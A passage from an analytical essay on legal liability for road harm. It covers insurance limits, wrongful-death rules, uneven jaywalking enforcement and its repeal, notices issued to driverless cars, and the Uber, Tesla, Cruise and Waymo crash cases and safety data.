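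When injuries are grave, the driver's policy limit affects what the victim recovers more than the value of the claim does. If a driver has $50,000 of insurance and no savings, a victim who has lost $60,000 and another who has lost $2 million will both get about $50,000. A seriously injured person may also be unable to work, which makes it hard to wait more than a year for a better offer.

The committee's report argued for letting drivers opt out of suits over pain and suffering, so the committee had an interest in showing how badly the existing system worked. However, Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that criticises no-fault plans, accepts the same evidence and also quotes RAND as saying that seriously injured people rarely recover even their economic losses.

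Blincoe and colleagues give newer estimates of what motor insurance pays towards medical costs and lost work, including household work. The amounts per person below are their totals divided by the number of people injured or killed, including those who received nothing.

| Severity of injury | Losses per person | Motor insurance pays | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $5,400 | $4,600 | 86% |
| Moderate | $45,300 | $31,300 | 69% |
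| Serious | $201,000 | $116,900 | 58% |
| Severe | $535,000 | $146,300 | 27% |
| Critical | $796,200 | $146,400 | 18% |
| Fatal | $1,395,400 | $162,500 | 12% |

Payments stop rising at around $150,000 because the model assumes that 55% of injured people claim and that policy limits average $254,500 per person. The second figure is an estimate for 1988, adjusted for inflation. So although the dollar amounts are for 2019, the pattern depends heavily on what researchers believed about claims and insurance some thirty years earlier. The pattern therefore gives only weak independent support to RAND's 9%.

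The two sources differ most on small injuries, where RAND's figure is 250% and Blincoe and colleagues' is 86%. This is probably because Blincoe and colleagues' newer estimates exclude payments for pain and suffering and average the rest over everyone who was hurt, whether or not they claimed. People who claim for small injuries may therefore be overpaid, even if people with small injuries in general are not.

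### Deaths without dependants

A wrongful-death claim compensates survivors for their losses, which in many states mainly means the money the victim would have provided. The claim can be large if the victim was a well-paid parent of three, but may be almost nothing if the victim was a child, a pensioner or a single person. Amy Cohen, whose 12-year-old son Sammy was killed by a driver in 2013, told Streetsblog NYC that in the civil process her child "wasn't worth anything". Medical bills and the time the victim spent suffering in hospital can also raise the sum, so a family may recover less if the victim dies instantly than if the victim dies after a month in intensive care.

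In 2016, an off-duty police officer hit and killed Jack Koval, 22, in a Manhattan crosswalk. Witnesses said the officer had sped around other drivers who had stopped to let Koval cross, but prosecutors did not charge the officer. Koval had just started a job on Wall Street at $85,000 a year. Because he supported nobody, his parents could not recover any of his future income, even though he was their only child and might well have helped them in retirement. After seven years of legal proceedings, the driver agreed to pay $100 a month for ten years to a summer camp Koval had attended, a total of $12,000, or about seven weeks of Koval's salary.

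Koval's mother, Bobbi, said the family cared more about accountability than the amount, and she sees the payments as an admission of guilt. The monthly instalments matter to her because they make the driver think about what he did. A company could pay the same $12,000 in one transfer without anyone there needing to think about it again.

New York's Grieving Families Act would give bereaved families three and a half years to sue for grief and anguish. Both chambers of the legislature had passed it by September 2023, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December and vetoed another version in December 2024, so families still could not sue for these harms at the end of 2024.

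### The same injury with two defendants

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, whose medical bills, lost earnings and pain come to $1 million. The driver has the minimum insurance California has required since January 2025, which covers $30,000 for one person's injuries. He has few assets and agrees to pay $100 a month for ten years, as in the Koval settlement. Now suppose instead that the vehicle belongs to a company that is liable for the same mistake and can pay in full. In both cases the cyclist's lawyer takes a third.

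| | Driver with minimum cover | Company able to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Damages owed | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Paid by liability insurance | $30,000 | Any split |
| Paid from own assets | $12,000 | Any split |
| Total paid | $42,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Lawyer's share | $14,000 | $333,000 |
| Left for the cyclist | $28,000 | $667,000 |

The company pays almost 24 times as much, although the law judged both defendants by the same standard and found them equally at fault. Changing the standard would not help the cyclist in the first case. If California made drivers strictly liable, he would still pay only $42,000, and she would still keep $28,000 of it. Requiring drivers to carry $1 million of insurance would close the gap without any change to the rules on fault. (A real company might fight the claim and settle for less, and a real cyclist might have underinsured-motorist cover of her own.)

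Insurance data show a smaller difference in the same direction. In 2018, according to Blincoe and colleagues, the average injury payment was $13,008 on personal policies and $52,520 on commercial ones. Commercial drivers are generally subject to the same negligence law as everybody else. Their employers tend to have higher insurance limits and more assets, but lorries also cause worse injuries than cars, and the averages don't show how much of the difference comes from each.

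The assumptions behind the estimates for deaths suggest that roughly half of the overall shortfall is due to ability to pay. Losses average about $1.4 million per death, of which motor insurance pays about $160,000. If policies had no limits and 55% of families still claimed, insurers would pay about $770,000 per death, which would close about half of the gap. The other half comes from deaths that lead to no liability claim, either because nobody else was at fault or because the family did not pursue one. This calculation has the same weaknesses as the 1991 claiming rate, and it assumes that all of a victim's lost earnings are recoverable, which is not true for someone like Koval.

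Koval's case shows why the legal rules have to be considered separately from the defendant's wealth. The small monthly payments seem to reflect the driver's lack of money, and Streetsblog NYC mentions no payment from an insurer. But even a very rich company would not have owed Koval's parents his lost income, because the rule for victims who were single and had no dependants applies to companies as well as drivers.

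Drivers also share the cost of their mistakes with many other people. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that crashes cost the United States $340 billion in 2019. Crashes killed 36,500 people that year, close to the 36,640 deaths in 2025 reported in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Private insurers paid about 54% of the 2019 cost, victims about 23%, taxpayers 9%, and others, including hospitals, charities and motorists stuck in the resulting traffic, about 14%. These shares cover economic costs only. Including lost quality of life brings the total to nearly $1.4 trillion. An at-fault driver with adequate insurance may personally pay only a higher premium.

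In *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*, an older essay on self-driving cars, Templeton argues that who is liable matters less than people think, because the people who buy and drive cars end up paying either way, through premiums or the price of the car. He makes an exception for the size of the award. A car maker has more money than a driver, and he thinks a court might assign it more of the liability for the same accident. If he is right, a defendant's ability to pay affects how much fault the court assigns as well as how much the injured person can collect, and a company could end up worse off than a driver on both counts.

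## Jaywalking and traffic tickets: rules that are seldom or unevenly enforced

A pedestrian who broke a traffic rule may recover less in damages after a crash, even if the police almost never enforce that rule. *Jaywalking* is the everyday name for several offences, such as crossing against a signal, crossing away from a crosswalk, or stepping into the road without giving way to cars. The details vary by place, and few pedestrians know them. According to ProPublica's *Walking While Black*, police in Jacksonville, Florida, can choose from 28 pedestrian statutes, one of which requires pedestrians to cross at a right angle.

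In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton traces the idea of jaywalking to the early motor age. People had always walked where they liked in the street, and when cars began to kill them in large numbers, the public mostly blamed the drivers. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, and motoring groups used it to ridicule people who crossed in the old way. Kansas City banned jaywalking in 1912. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would limit cars to 25 mph. The motor industry defeated the proposal and then pushed harder for rules on pedestrians, and a 1925 Los Angeles ordinance became a model for other cities. So jaywalking laws were partly an answer to who should take the blame when a new machine kills people.

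### Who gets the tickets

New York City police wrote 463 summonses in 2023 for crossing against a signal, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Brooklyn Pol* (2024). That is about one for every 18,000 residents. If the average New Yorker crossed illegally just once a week, the police ticketed fewer than one crossing in 900,000.

West Side Spirit's *Jaywalking No Longer a Crime in NYC* reports that 426 of the 463 summonses went to Black or Latino people and 27 to non-Hispanic whites. In the first three months of 2024 the police wrote 228 more, about twice the previous year's pace. Black and Latino people, who make up 49% of the population, received 96.5% of those for which the police recorded race. Four of the city's 77 police precincts issued 30% of the tickets. (The radio station Michigan Public (2024) gives 786 summonses for the first half of 2024, with 77% going to Black or Hispanic people,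 but this count apparently covers other pedestrian offences too.)

Comparing ticket recipients with the resident population can mislead in a single precinct. In the precinct that includes downtown Brooklyn, Black people are 10.3% of residents and received 88% of the tickets, but there were only 17 tickets, and many people who walk there live elsewhere. Small numbers and visitors don't explain the citywide figure, which could reflect even enforcement only if white New Yorkers almost never crossed against the light.

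ProPublica and the Florida Times-Union analysed 2,208 pedestrian tickets issued in Jacksonville between January 2012 and July 2017. EJI's *Analysis Finds Tickets Disproportionately Issued to Black Pedestrians* (2017) notes that Black people received 55% of the tickets but made up 29% of the population, so they were nearly three times as likely as others to get one. Residents of the three poorest ZIP codes were nearly six times as likely to get a ticket as people in the rest of the city.

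Many of the tickets were also wrong. The most common ticket was for crossing outside a crosswalk, which Florida forbids only between neighbouring intersections that both have traffic signals. According to ProPublica's *How We Calculated the Risks of Walking While Black*, the reporters looked up each location on Google Street View and found that at least half of these tickets were for places where the rule did not apply. A mistaken ticket could still do lasting damage. ProPublica later reported that unpaid pedestrian tickets had led to hundreds of suspended driving licences.

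The sheriff's office called the tickets essential for preventing deaths. Across the county's census tracts, however, the correlation between tickets and fatal pedestrian crashes was only 0.37 (1 would be a perfect correlation), or 0.57 when the reporters included crashes that caused severe injuries. The first figure is noisy because there were only 191 fatal crashes, and neither correlation can show whether tickets prevent crashes. But the police do not seem to have concentrated closely on the most dangerous streets. Seven per cent of the tickets came with criminal charges, most often for drug possession, and the sheriff's second-in-command said that a pedestrian ticket can establish grounds for a search.

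Supporters of reform in California made a similar case. They cited state records from 2018 to 2020 in which police stopped Black people for jaywalking up to four and a half times as often as white people, relative to population.

Jaywalking is an awkward human baseline for AI. Police almost never enforce the rule against most people but enforce it noticeably more often against some, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerously those people cross. Few people would want rules for machines to be enforced the same way.

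### Repeal, and deaths afterwards

In March 2021, Virginia barred police from stopping people solely for jaywalking. California's Freedom to Walk Act, in force since January 2023, allows a stop only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. Nevada has replaced criminal penalties with a civil fine, and Denver has also decriminalised jaywalking.

Marcelo (2024) reported in *Crossing against the light?* that New York City's reform became law in October 2024 without the mayor's signature. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 98* (2024) delays the change by 120 days, to late February 2025, although headlines announced that jaywalking was legal immediately. Pedestrians may now cross any road except a limited-access highway, at any point and against the signal. They must still yield to traffic that has the right of way, but failing to yield is no longer a violation.

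City officials had opposed legalisation. Streetsblog USA's *New York City Wants to Keep Jaywalking Illegal* (2024) quotes a senior transport official, Margaret Forgione, who feared it would "send the message out that it's OK to walk anywhere at any time". The evidence so far is inconclusive. Pedestrian deaths rose in Virginia in the two years after its reform, as they did nationally, and fell in California in the first year after its reform. New York's transport department reported about a third fewer traffic deaths in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but a congestion charge had begun in Manhattan that January. No controlled study seems to have isolated the effect of any of these laws. Removing the threat of a ticket is unlikely to have had a large effect in New York, where the risk of getting one was already tiny. Forgione's worry about the message is harder to dismiss, because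 people may follow a rule even when nobody enforces it.

### Fault without a ticket

Even after repeal, a driver's lawyer can still argue that an injured pedestrian crossed carelessly. Under the New York law, everyone keeps a duty of due care for their own safety and that of others, explicitly including people who cross against the signal or outside a crosswalk. The Council had delayed the bill for two weeks because campaigners thought it put too much blame on pedestrians, according to Streetsblog USA's *Modified 'Jaywalking' Repeal Passes NYC Council* (2024).

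Suppose a speeding car hits a pedestrian crossing mid-block, and her losses come to $400,000. Comparative fault reduces a victim's payment by her share of the blame, so if a jury assigns her 25%, she loses up to $100,000. That is up to 400 times the maximum fine under New York's old jaywalking rule, which was $250, and she would almost certainly never have been ticketed. In effect, a court enforces the rule against her for the first time after she has been hurt.

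Whether she really loses the $100,000 depends on who hit her. The table compares a driver who has $50,000 of insurance and no savings with a company that can pay in full. The last row applies *contributory negligence*, an older rule that a few states still use. Under it, a victim whose own carelessness helped cause the crash generally recovers nothing.

| How the court treats her crossing | Damages owed | Driver pays | Company pays |
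|---|---|---|---|
| No fault on her part | $400,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| 25% at fault, comparative fault | $300,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Partly at fault, contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Comparative fault costs the pedestrian the full $100,000 if she sues the company, but nothing if she sues the underinsured driver, who could not have paid that money anyway. Robotaxi companies therefore have much more reason than most drivers to argue about where a pedestrian was crossing. As driverless cars spread, the written rules on jaywalking may matter more in court, even while cities stop enforcing them.

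Virginia is one of the states that keep contributory negligence. Police there can no longer stop a pedestrian for jaywalking alone, but she can still lose her whole claim because she jaywalked.

### Should a car expect jaywalkers?

On a street where everybody jaywalks, a company has a weak defence if it argues that its car obeyed every rule and the pedestrian had no right to be there. A careful human driver expects people to step out between parked cars and slows down, and the duty of care in the New York law covers drivers as well as pedestrians. Software should meet the same standard. The need for this became clear in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed outside a crosswalk in Arizona.

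Many people drive slightly above the speed limit, so a company judged by ordinary behaviour could program its self-driving cars to do the same and defend this by pointing to other drivers. If the company were judged strictly by the written rules, its car might get stuck behind a parked delivery van because passing it would mean crossing a solid line. It seems reasonable to require the car to follow the written rules, with exceptions for cases like the van, and to anticipate what people actually do. A pedestrian's jaywalking would then reduce her compensation only if she crossed carelessly in the circumstances, and the company could not claim that the jaywalking was unexpected.

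Cautious driving can also lead to crashes. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a study in which 58% of the automated-car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. These can happen when a car brakes harder than the driver behind expects. Federal investigators looked into hard braking by Cruise's robotaxis and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

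The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled a further problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the driver each want the other to give way but both want to avoid a collision. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers because a driver might be distracted, drunk or aggressive. If a car will always stop, the pedestrian's best move is to cross.

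Suppose that crossing now rather than waiting saves a pedestrian time worth 10 cents, and that being hit would cost her $100,000. Crossing is worth the risk only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. That rules out crossing in front of a human driver who fails to stop once in 1,000 times, but not in front of a sufficiently reliable self-driving car. People will therefore make these cars stop more often as the cars get better at stopping.

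Millard-Ball thinks this could slow automated cars so much in city centres that people prefer to drive themselves. Cities might instead accept that pedestrians have taken over the streets, or try to control them with fences and tickets. The cars' cameras could supply the evidence for those tickets, and a rule that is now hardly enforced would then be heavily enforced without any change in its wording.

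The model depends on pedestrians recognising an automated car and being confident that it will stop. Many may lack that confidence. In a University of California, Berkeley survey cited by the California Assembly, only 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted automated vehicles. Trust could grow with experience, so the effect Millard-Ball describes may appear gradually.

### Citing a car with no driver

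Until recently, driverless cars that broke traffic rules in California had "gotten away with it", as the Miami Herald put it. The police could issue traffic tickets only to drivers, so they had nobody to ticket.

Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 California law by Phil Ting, who also wrote the Freedom to Walk Act, created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Officers have been able to issue these notices since July 2026. An officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it with the registration papers in the car or hand it to a company employee at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the company's address, according to the California DMV. It records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. The DMV can then ask for video and for data on the car's speed, steering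 and braking, which is much better evidence than an officer usually has against a human driver.

The procedure's weakness is that it relies on the company to forward the complaint against itself, since the police do not have to send the department a copy. The California Assembly could not establish how an officer would check that the company had done so.

A person who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence, but the rules specify no penalty for a notice, as the California Assembly pointed out. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* nonetheless described the notices as "mirroring the consequences faced by human drivers".

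| After running a red light in California | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The driver | The manufacturer |
| Fine | About $500 with fees | None specified |
| Licence points | One | None specified |
| After repeated violations | Suspension at a fixed number of points | Whatever the department decides |
| Who loses permission to drive | One person | Possibly the whole fleet |

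California could not simply apply its points system to a company. A person who collects four points in a year can lose their licence. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, about as far as a typical American would drive in 4,700 years. If a careful person gets one ticket every ten years, an equally careful fleet would have collected about 470 tickets and passed the four-point limit within days. A fair version would compare the fleet's violations per mile with those of human drivers.

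The department has seldom used its discretion to impose sanctions. By June 2026, it had acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, since it first allowed automated cars on public roads, according to the California Assembly. Pony.ai lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. Sanctions were rare partly because the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, which is a drastic response to an illegal turn. Rules adopted in April 2026 let it cut a fleet's size, hours or area instead, or require a person in the car. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's use of freeways was a restriction of this narrower kind, although *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the department still called the cars an "imminent hazard".

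The department does not seem to have published a count of the notices issued since July, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often officers use them. Because a notice carries no fine, officers may not think it worth the paperwork.

Parking tickets are much better documented, because they are issued to the vehicle and don't require a driver. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) found that Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by 19 July 2026. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) put the fines since the start of 2025 at $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo's service grew quickly over this period, so the totals do not show that its cars were parking worse. The incentives are odd, though, because Waymo pays about $115 when one of its cars is badly parked but nothing directly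 when one runs a red light.

In Austin, Texas, 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets came from a single parking habit, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). If one software change could end that habit, it would prevent more than three-quarters of these tickets. No fine could change the behaviour of 64 separate drivers so quickly, which is a reason to report repeated violations to someone who can change the software.

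California has added a fine for companies whose robotaxis block emergency crews. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and an emergency dispatcher who rang the company spent 53 minutes on hold. Senate Bill 1246, which responds to such failures, requires companies to warn local authorities of system-wide failures and to provide somebody who can help at the scene (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). Companies will face fines of up to $10,000 if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The maximum is about 20 times what a person pays for running a red light. But the fine applies only after half an hour, whereas a person who blocks a fire engine has to move at once.

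## What has happened when automated cars caused harm

Responsibility for a crash involving an automated car has depended largely on whether anyone was sitting behind the wheel. A company testing a car usually pays an employee to sit there and take over if the system fails. In a driver-assistance car, the driver has that job, and in a driverless car nobody does. The four best-known American cases cover all three arrangements.

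### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, leaving ample time to stop. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and kept restarting its prediction of her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for another second. Uber had built in that delay so that false alarms would not make the car stop violently, and had also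 disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

That left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, as the only backup. Her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and did little to check that the remaining person was watching the road. It listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

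In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020 and pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Members of Herzberg's family settled with Uber for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of her death. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

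Local counts of prosecutions show that a driver who fails to see someone crossing a dark road mid-block often faces no serious charge. Vasquez was in a worse position because looking at a phone is a choice. But Uber had also made choices, calmly and in advance. It decided to test at night with one employee, no emergency braking and software that did not expect jaywalkers. New York courts distinguish between creating a risk and failing to perceive one, and by that distinction Uber's decision looks at least as blameworthy as her glance away.

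### The Gardena prosecution

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S came off a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering the car and controlling its speed. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, had a hand on the wheel but had not touched the brake for six minutes.

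Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. This was apparently the first American felony case over a fatal crash involving a widely used driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest and in 2023 received two years of probation. A judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, though the victims' families sued both the company and Riad.

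Mary Fong Lau, who killed a family of four in San Francisco while driving without automation, also received two years of probation. Two cases prove little, but Autopilot does not seem to have changed Riad's legal position much. The law treated him as the driver, and he had let the car run a red light at more than 70 mph.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet under it. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The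 human driver fled, and the police had apparently still not found them a year later.

The hit-and-run driver caused the initial collision, and Cruise's car made the injuries worse by dragging the victim. Cruise then told the press and officials about the initial collision but left out the dragging. Its lawyers later said that staff had planned to rely on a video to show regulators what happened, and that a poor internet connection had sometimes stopped it from playing properly.

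The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a human operator. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The pedestrian's settlement was between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports.

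Cruise also paid three penalties: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report, under an agreement that let it avoid a trial. All three were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for how its car drove. Concealment was easier to prove than careless driving, as it is with drivers who flee a crash.

### The Benavides verdict

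In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the plaintiffs who sued Tesla argued that the company had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, which made drivers inattentive, and that the technology was defective because it failed to recognise the parked SUV and brake.

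In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that both a defect and McGee's negligence had caused the harm. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million.

| | Share of fault | Share of compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | $86 million | None |
| Tesla | 33% | $43 million | $200 million |

Tesla therefore owes about $243 million. It doesn't owe McGee's share, because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. McGee had already settled with the victims separately, and Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer a few months before the verdict, according to aggregoctt's *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*.

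Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the court to rule that carmakers have no duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a jury can consistently think that the driver contributed more to this crash and still want to punish a company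 for how it designed or sold a product that thousands of other people use.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages, Electrek reported. The net figure is Tesla's $43 million share of the full $129 million. That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If the court applied the same ratio to the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the jury's punitive award would stand.

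Benavides is not a typical result, since Tesla won two earlier jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023. Tesla did not lose its permission to sell cars over either Gardena or Benavides, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million vehicles in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention.

### The moral crumple zone

A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can protect an automated system and its makers in a similar way, by taking the blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, attention settled more on the operators' mistakes than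 on the design of the systems they were using.

The Uber case fits Elish's argument best. Vasquez, the only person convicted, was an employee whose job was to watch a car that rarely required her to intervene, a task people are known to do badly. But she did have some control, since she could have watched the road. Her conviction supports Elish less than the fact that nobody who designed the system or decided how to staff the car was prosecuted.

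The Gardena crash is a weaker example of a driver absorbing the manufacturer's blame than it seems. Riad was convicted and Tesla was not, but he would probably have been convicted for running that red light in an ordinary car too. To show that he absorbed Tesla's share of the blame, one would have to show that a driver without Autopilot would have been treated more leniently, or that Tesla would have faced charges if there had been no driver to charge.

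The pattern nearly reverses for financial liability, which has fallen mostly on companies. The Benavides jury gave the driver two-thirds of the fault, as Elish would expect, but it also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages of almost five times its share of the compensation. In San Francisco, the human driver who started the crash disappeared, and Cruise paid millions. Prosecutors can prove a guilty mind much more easily in a person who looked at a phone than in a company of several thousand people, while an injured person's lawyer looks for a defendant who can pay. Elish's idea therefore describes criminal blame in these cases fairly well but civil liability badly.

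A driverless car has no operator inside to absorb the blame. The nearest people are a remote assistant, the pedestrian and the other drivers, and any of them might become the new crumple zone. Companies certainly have a motive to blame them, and also hold most of the video of the crash.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Several people died or were seriously injured in 2026 in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In most of the known cases, another vehicle started the crash. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), Waymo said that a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian pushing a cart and then swerved into a Waymo. Most of the other cases come from crash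 reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, which The Machine Record republishes in entries such as *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The table also includes a crash with minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026), because the Waymo itself struck the victim.

| Place and month | What reportedly happened | Worst injury | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica, January | A Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV | Minor | NHTSA |
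| Scottsdale, June | A speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo from behind | Serious | The Machine Record |
| Miami Beach, July | A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo | Serious | The Machine Record |
| Los Angeles, July | A car hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the Waymo's lane | Critical | ABC7 San Francisco |
| Dallas, August | A car hit a man, who then hit a Waymo | Fatal | CBS News |
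| Los Angeles, September | A speeding SUV crossed an intersection into oncoming traffic and hit a Waymo | Serious | The Machine Record |
| Atlanta, October | A speeding car hit an SUV, then a stationary Waymo | Serious | The Machine Record |

None of these accounts includes an official finding of fault, several come from Waymo itself, and the list is incomplete. Still, it would be hard to blame a car for being stopped at a red light. In a less serious crash in Denver that August, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that the driver was cited for following too closely.

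The Santa Monica crash is the hardest of these cases to judge. It happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only the driving after the child appeared. A careful and competent driver might already have been going more slowly, because drivers should expect a child to run out from between parked cars outside a school. NHTSA opened an investigation.

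Regulators have mostly acted on behaviour that had not yet hurt anybody. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, although no collisions had occurred (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 driving systems because cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, according to a letter from NHTSA. A month later it recalled 3,871 because cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA).

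The June recall did not solve the problem. Waymo reported eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. Around the same time, one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department justified the ban on the grounds that these incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures, and the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

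Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo filed two recalls that month. One covers the closed lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other covers cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

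A driver who strays into a construction zone without hitting anyone usually gets a ticket at most. The department's decision is still easy to defend, because Waymo knew about the fault and its first remedy had failed. A person who kept driving into construction zones after a warning would also be in trouble.

### How often the cars cause harm

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a 95% reduction, which implies that Waymo had about three and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

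These figures count every crash in which a Waymo was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 180, were rear-end collisions, which also had the smallest reduction of the common crash types, at 48%. If other drivers cause most of these collisions by following too closely, as the driver in Denver did, Waymo's cars *cause* even less harm than the 82% suggests, though the difference is smaller if sudden braking contributes to many of them.

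Independent evidence is consistent with this. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes varied a lot by city. It was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more of these crashes than human drivers. The whole comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles.

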